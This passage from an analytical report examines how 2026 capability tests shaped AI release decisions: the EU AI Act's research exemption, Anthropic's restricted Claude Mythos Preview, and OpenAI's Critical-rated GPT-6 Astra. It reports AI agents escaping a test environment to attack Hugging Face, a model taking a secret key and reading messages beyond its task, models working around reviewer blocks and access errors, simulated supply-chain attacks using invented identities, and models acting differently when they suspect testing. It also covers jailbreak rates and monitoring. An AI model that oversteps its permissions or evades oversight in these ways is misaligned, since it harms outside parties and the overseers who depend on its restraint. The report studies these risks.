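| California, SB 53 | Public summary at release, confidential summary for internal use | If the developer's framework requires it | If the developer's framework requires it |
| New York, RAISE | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | As in California | As in California |
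| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Documentation for the AI Office on request | Yes, to reduce systemic risks | If the Commission requires it |
| White House accord | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty |

The first cases may come soon. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

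On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Two days later the Commission was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could open in December, but the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

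*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The companies could argue that their models were still in testing during the attacks, which would put the incidents outside the Act.

The same article says that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase seems to mean trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it does not clearly describe an accidental escape, even one that led to an attack on a real company. The Commission may do better to argue that providers of the riskiest models have to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The exemption would also be much harder to claim if one of the models involved was already on sale in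 the EU.

If the companies' argument succeeds, the Act will barely apply to a model until it goes on sale. A developer could find during training that a model was extremely good at hacking and keep using it internally, with no duty under the Act to protect anyone from it. Developers may use the most dangerous models this way for months.

### How far the law makes findings bind

The federal rules that pushed school districts to drop D.A.R.E. were a clear case of imposed use, because the government decided which programmes had good enough evidence. Under the American state laws, the developer decides which findings matter and what should follow from them, and the state holds it to those decisions. The laws are still worth having, because before 2026 OpenAI could have ignored its framework without breaking any law written to hold developers to their published rules, and now it risks a penalty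 for doing so.

The penalty may be too small to matter, though. In the invented example from the first section, a developer that itself bore a loss of 1.5 from a dangerous release was about 0.08 worse off if it kept its promise to add safeguards after a positive result. If the release is worth $100 million to the company, breaking the promise saves it about $8 million. California's $1 million fine would not change its choice even if it were certain to be caught. If the company has a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, and a 2% chance of paying it would be enough to make keeping the promise the better choice. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost the company much more than California's fine, so the law has more effect than the fine alone would, but these costs are much less predictable.

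The GPT-5.3-Codex case gives only weak evidence that SB 53 changed a decision. OpenAI's framework had required misuse safeguards for High models since April 2025, before the law existed. The law may be the reason OpenAI explained its reading of the disputed words on launch day, since it would have had less need to do so without a legal duty to follow its framework. But there is no public sign that the law led OpenAI to add the misalignment safeguards.

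A legal duty to follow their own frameworks also gives developers a reason to promise less. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific requirement. If OpenAI had promised "appropriate measures for internal use", nobody could have shown that it broke the promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, but a company's lawyers might conclude that its framework was too detailed.

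Clearer wording might not solve this. OpenAI has promised a clarification that would limit the requirement to models with long-range autonomy. This would be more precise than the old text but weaker than the old text's most natural reading. The clarified rule would also depend heavily on OpenAI's own judgment as long as the company has no robust test of autonomy.

Regulators could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting some thresholds and safeguards themselves, as the first version of New York's bill did crudely. This would be difficult while the tests are poor and change every few months. A more modest step would be to require developers to publish their interpretation of an unclear rule before testing the model it affects, and to hold them to the stricter reading if they don't. OpenAI could still have chosen the reading it prefers, but it would have had to do so before learning that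 GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three hacking tests.

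## Claude Mythos Preview: access restricted in April 2026

Two months after the dispute over what a written rule required for GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic had a model that was much better at hacking, and no rule in its own policy specified how to handle it. On 7 April 2026, the company announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix security flaws.

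### What the tests found

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking over the machine. Earlier models had become good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview could do both.

Anthropic's older tests were too easy to show this. The model solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from a public benchmark, on every attempt, so the company turned to real software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated system and asking the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, tested its guesses and wrote a report, usually with no further help.

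In a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of apparently serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The figure of "thousands" is partly an extrapolation, because human experts had checked only 198 of the reports. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those.

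The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling to the public. The last two rows come from the British government's tests.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Complete takeovers in a test on about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
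| Simulated company network, average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Same network, complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The Firefox result is the most striking, but nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a hijacked page can do. When Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

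The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated network attack that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It failed on a second network, which included industrial control systems. Neither network had active defenders, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

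In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that overcame some of these limits. It completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Who received access, and why

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

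The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a system often must do what an attacker does. Allowing such requests only makes sense if Anthropic trusts the users, so the choice of partners was the main safeguard.

Anthropic's argument was largely about timing. Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated bug-finding tools had. But software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and attackers could benefit first if AI developers released such models carelessly. A later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), described the model's skill at building exploits as "one of our primary motivations" for the restriction.

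Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

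### A choice outside the policy

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so the company restricted access on its own judgement.

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed in a system card under version 3 of the policy. The assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and AI that dramatically speeds up research, while a separate chapter covered hacking. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, although it had written in the Glasswing announcement that the spread of hacking abilities like the model's could have "severe" consequences for economies and national security. These statements are compatible because the policy uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. But they show that the policy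 left out a danger serious enough for Anthropic to keep its best model off the market.

The accompanying risk report did not fill this gap. It covered the risk that the model might tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it. Anthropic judged this risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.

Mythos Preview would probably have rated at least High for hacking under OpenAI's framework, and it might have come close to Critical, since it found and exploited unknown flaws by itself. Anthropic's policy required less than OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic did more than OpenAI's framework would have required for a High rating. A good framework is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a cautious decision.

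Relying on judgement left Anthropic without a test for ending the restriction. It had said the safeguards must be good enough, but not how many hours of attack they should withstand or who would decide. Different management could also have released the model in April without breaking the policy.

Early signs from training had already affected a smaller decision. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of the model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely on 24 February. The company had never run such a check before.

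### How long the restriction lasted

By 30 April, OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.5. Willison pointed out that it was already available to anyone, unlike Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks in the AI Security Institute's advanced suite, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the simulated network attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

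On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that Mythos-level models would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic then said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original group, which had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Eighteen days after the prediction, Anthropic itself released a Mythos-level model, but blocked its hacking abilities.

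Anthropic released the new model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards removed, was for Glasswing partners. When classifiers detect a risky request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers cover hacking and most questions about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

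Anthropic said it could now release the model because these safeguards were "robust enough". Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. This evidence was better than an assurance alone, but Anthropic decided whether it was sufficient only after seeing the results.

Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either version. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the danger.

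Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

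The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

This was imposed use, and all the model's users lost access within hours of the order. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the finding showed little extra danger. Officials who impose a finding also have to interpret it correctly, which was a similar problem with the federal list of approved drug programmes. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* defended the government, arguing that it hardly mattered whether this model was powerful enough to justify the order, because a later one would be.

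In September, Anthropic kept separate public and restricted versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). In October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

### Risk, computing capacity and publicity

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this suspicion was growing as Anthropic's service became less reliable. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. According to AI Directory's summary of comments to the Financial Times, the security expert Bruce Schneier also thought Anthropic might lack the computing power to offer the model more widely, but he considered the broader risk from AI-assisted hacking real.

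A shortage of computing power may well have made the restriction easier to accept, but it doesn't explain the terms, because a company short of capacity could charge more or limit each customer's use. Anthropic did something like this in June with Fable 5, which it sold to anyone who paid by use but planned to remove from subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. With Mythos Preview, it chose organisations that maintain important software and gave them free use.

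The June release also provides evidence about why Anthropic restricted access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model at the same price, but Anthropic offered the version with hacking safeguards to everyone and the version without them only to selected users. The risk of hacking can explain this difference, but computing capacity cannot. This is strong evidence about Anthropic's reasons in June but weaker evidence about its reasons in April, when it may have had less capacity and did not offer a version with these safeguards.

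Commercial motives are harder to rule out. A model supposedly too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and Glasswing gave Anthropic a reason to work closely with some of the world's largest technology companies. Stratechery also asked why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic cited its safeguards, and it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. Dianne Penn of Anthropic gave Nolan (2026) the same reason. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan's article, also notes that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares.

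That timing and the arrival of GPT-5.5 suggest that commercial pressure may have helped end the restriction. Such pressure explains less well why the restriction began, because Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

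The choice of partners fits well with a wish to give defenders time, but the head start was short, because GPT-5.5 was on sale within about three weeks. Anthropic allows software makers up to 135 days before it publishes a flaw, so a flaw it reported on 7 April might have stayed secret until 20 August. A flaw can also remain dangerous after it is fixed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can study a published fix to learn about the flaw, then attack machines whose owners have not installed the fix.

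Critics also doubted that the model was so unusual. In May, Schneier (2026) added in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a smaller, cheaper model could do just as well with more help from its user. This is a serious objection to the idea that restricting one model stops attackers from using AI to find flaws.

It is less persuasive about exploits. In one benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview used 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to gain full control of the target program. None of the other models did this for any flaw under the same conditions. Epoch AI, which collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks, also called the model a major advance in exploit development. Still, the institute's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that Anthropic's lead in overall attack ability was brief.

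### What the findings changed

The restriction seems to me a clear case of instrumental use. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build exploits far better than its predecessor, and limited who could use it and for what. Opus 4.6, which scored much lower on the same tests, was on general sale. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the terms of access closely match the danger Anthropic had found.

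The findings affected the release, even if they also changed how people thought about AI and hacking, and even though Anthropic benefited from the publicity.

The evidence that test results affected the release is stronger here than for Claude Opus 4, where they changed the safeguards at most and did not visibly affect the release. It would be stronger still if Anthropic had published a plan, made before the tests, to sell Mythos Preview generally. Without one, we can't rule out that limited capacity would have kept the first release small anyway. But I think a release kept small for that reason would probably have gone to paying customers with all kinds of uses, not only to people repairing software.

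## GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical cyber rating

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no rule in its policy required it to. Four months later, OpenAI had a model with similar strengths and a framework that did set consequences. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest danger level, Critical, in cybersecurity. On 3 September, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra but let only vetted users access its most advanced hacking functions.

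### From the warning to the release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. Work that already met the controls could continue.

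Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, which calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI listed its new controls in the same post that announced the finding, so in practice the halt covered only work that didn't yet comply with them. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused.

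| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's test agents break into the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI stops some research work |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical and pauses Astra work that does not meet the new controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week training pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
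| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again |

The late September pause came about three weeks after the release, so it cannot have been part of the decision to release GPT-6 Astra.

### What the Hugging Face break-in explains

SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) reports that in July several OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets published by others. OpenAI had been running the models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exercises that give an agent a known software flaw and ask it to write a working exploit. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a secret string stored on the target machine. The agents got out of the test environment and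 compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some extremely difficult exercises in the set as central to the incident.

Astra was not one of the models involved. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in.

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

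The break-in explains the two-week pause far better than the finding about Astra does. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure, and the pause covered more than Astra. The finding can look like the cause because OpenAI described it and the pause in one post on 18 August and called the whole thing "pacing". The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which can be true if it had already planned some of them.

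The table gives the most likely cause of each measure.

| Measure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's | The break-in |
| Monitoring all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | Mainly the break-in |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The capability finding |
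| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The capability finding |
| Holding back the largest planned training run | Probably both |
| Monitoring customers' use of Astra for misaligned actions | The capability finding, using methods OpenAI had developed internally |

OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. It held back the large training run for future versions of Astra while it raised the standards for the training environment. That decision is hard to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI raised the standards in response to the break-in, but it applied the strictest ones to Astra because of what the model might be able to do.

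The accident therefore disrupted training more broadly than the test result did, interrupting work on all of OpenAI's newest models rather than just one. That isn't very surprising, since a break-in at another company shows that containment has failed, while a test score only shows how bad a failure could be. Still, only part of the August slowdown is evidence that capability tests change decisions.

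OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. If the system flags a probable violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

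OpenAI's explanation of the rating concerns unknown flaws, and so does most of its evidence.

Astra's most striking score, 100% on ExploitBench, is also one of the least reliable. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the later fix, and has to build an exploit. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried.

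OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, which dated from 2023, but then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to get in. Recalling known flaws would help an attacker whose target had not installed old updates, but it is weak evidence that the model can find new ones.

OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

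For the expert assessments, OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and a few standard research tools. The model could use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some normal protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test on a well-defended operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

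Outside testers also found a large improvement, but they placed the upper limit of the model's abilities lower. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges on real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
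| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. For the browser test, for example, Irregular had switched off the sandbox.

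This matters because the definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. The published successes against such systems come from OpenAI's own experts and cover one browser and one operating system. These experts may have given the model more time or more assistants than Irregular did, which would explain the different results. Still, OpenAI could easily have cited Irregular's findings and the word "many" to keep Astra at High. It instead chose the more burdensome reading, whereas it had read its rules narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

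### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. An attacker might get it to help, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

The main published result on Astra's resistance to attackers is that it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had other models write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those prompts.

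A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor protection on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but stopping a persistent attacker still requires more than one barrier.

OpenAI therefore added several other safeguards. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check tests whether it is harmful. A separate model reads suspicious conversations and blocks dangerous replies. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers risky.

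Four outside companies tested the combined system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's internal testers found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard rules, which outsiders cannot, so customers would have had more difficulty finding the same jailbreaks.

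Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI limited the public version to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. OpenAI gave the more advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. When asked for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

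But GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same gap, at 5% and 90%, and OpenAI was already blocking most exploit writing by the public before it had a Critical model. For misuse, the new rating mostly led OpenAI to strengthen its existing protections and open the model to defenders more slowly.

### Safeguards against the model's own actions

OpenAI based a test on the break-in to see whether Astra would attack systems outside its task. Staff took the hardest ExploitGym exercises and planted a second flag in a nearby internal service that the agent had no permission to attack. Stealing this flag was easier than solving the exercise, so an agent that repeatedly failed would have an incentive to do what the July agents had done.

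In the figures OpenAI published on 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The system card puts Sol's rate at its highest effort setting at 55.4%, and at 59.6% in a slightly updated version of the test that OpenAI ran later that month. Astra's rate was still zero in the updated test.

Astra also did better than Sol in other tests. After an automatic reviewer rejected an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When a warning or an access error blocked them, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff with each model, and a monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the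 key to read messages.

In any of these tests, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that had three days with a nearly final version, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence either way. When OpenAI counted only the replayed tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This only partly addresses the problem, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

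OpenAI acknowledged that a zero on the decoy test did not show that Astra would respect every boundary, since the test covered only two planted services. The company expanded on this limitation six days after the release.

As a second barrier, OpenAI began monitoring for signs that Astra was exceeding its instructions when customers used it with tools. The monitoring system can stop a task, but it runs while the model is working, so some harm may occur before it does. It also cannot automatically pause some requests from software developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes this barrier less reliable.

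### Why OpenAI thought the risk was low enough

After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards met the framework's standard for release.

OpenAI argued that to misuse Astra, an attacker would have to defeat several barriers repeatedly while the company looked for suspicious accounts. To prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI relied mainly on the model's good behaviour and treated monitoring as an additional safeguard. The company wrote that it was confident in releasing Astra, despite the decline in monitoring, because the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions.

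That comparison does not quite support the conclusion. A model that oversteps half as often as its predecessor may still be more dangerous if each overstep can do far more damage. To use invented numbers, if Sol attacked an outside system once in a million tasks and Astra once in two million, but Astra's attacks were five times as likely to succeed, Astra would carry out two and a half times as many successful attacks over the same number of tasks. OpenAI needed evidence that Astra's misbehaviour was rare enough for a Critical model, which a comparison with a High model cannot provide.

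### The UK institute's simulated attacks

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a less reassuring result from its tests of Astra before the release. It gave the model difficult hacking evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside Astra, so it could not reach any real system. AISI switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt.

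In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to its task. It wrote malicious code and invented identities to submit it, sometimes contributing harmless code first to win the maintainers' trust. Such attacks are called supply-chain attacks because everyone who installs the altered software receives the malicious code.

The press and the system card gave quite different rates for this behaviour.

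| Source | Instructions about scope | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, 3 September | Internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 (12%) | No figure |
| System card, 3 September | Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | No figure |
| AISI's later report, main tests | Asked only to complete the evaluation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| AISI's later report, ten scenarios most likely to cause attacks | Before clarification | 26 of 50 (52%) | No figure |
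| Same ten scenarios | Anything unlisted is out of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) | No figure |

The later figures come from *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The 52% and 8% are high because AISI had picked the scenarios that caused the most trouble. The 29.2% is higher than the earlier 12% even though it counts only complete attacks, which would normally lower the rate, so AISI probably used different scenarios or settings in the later tests. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. The 29.2% is better for comparing models because it comes with a figure for Sol, while the 12% and 0.4% are what OpenAI reported when it released the model.

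All the figures show that clearer instructions greatly reduce the attacks without eliminating them. This is encouraging for careful users, but many people give vague instructions. Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after only an automated message, even when it had recognised the message as automated.

OpenAI's tests and AISI's therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. On the planted decoys, Sol misbehaved in more than half of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. This may be partly because Astra is more skilled, since a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model may start one without finishing. Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation. If so, its attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems, although AISI pointed out that other models had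 mistaken parts of real environments for simulations before doing harm.

Neither set of tests settles how Astra behaves in the real world. But OpenAI's case for release relied on Astra being better behaved than Sol, and Astra behaved worse in at least one outside test. The system card reported Astra's attacks prominently enough, but readers learned how Sol compared only when AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after release.

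### The December network test

AISI's next major test again measured ability. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company with much better security than the one Mythos Preview had broken into in April. AISI had reviewed the design for weaknesses and had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

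GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

The test conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the cybersecurity safeguards, as the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes. A member of the public could not simply ask either model to do the same to a real company.

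Subject to those limits, the test is good outside evidence for the Critical rating. It also fills a gap in OpenAI's evidence, because it required a complete attack on a well-defended network, while OpenAI's experts had mostly tested whether Astra could break individual programs. The test did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

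### Did the framework work?

On a favourable view, OpenAI did roughly what it had promised. It set the threshold in advance, announced within a day or so that it might have crossed it, and stopped work that wasn't secure enough. It then confirmed the rating, though it had some grounds for avoiding it.

The best evidence that the rating mattered is that OpenAI gave less protection to two GPT-6 models it rated High. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September, got the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models rather than Astra's full set. All three GPT-6 models came out after the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't explain why Astra had more protection. Cost might explain some of the difference, since Sol and Luna are cheaper models and monitoring is expensive, but the difference is what we would expect under the framework.

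On the unfavourable view, OpenAI's most serious rating delayed a release by only a few weeks. Even that may overstate the rating's effect. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't tell by how much without a release date from before the finding. The break-in also caused some of the delay. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough, even though it wanted to sell the model.

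Whether OpenAI had good enough evidence by 3 September seems to matter more than the number of weeks. The framework requires adequate safeguards but sets no minimum delay, and a company that prepares well should be able to release sooner. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against hacking since February. The evidence on misuse was fairly strong. There were several barriers and tight limits on exploit writing, and four outside teams failed to find a serious jailbreak. The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was much weaker. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and AISI was still trying to find out whether Astra attacked outside projects because it had detected that they were simulated.

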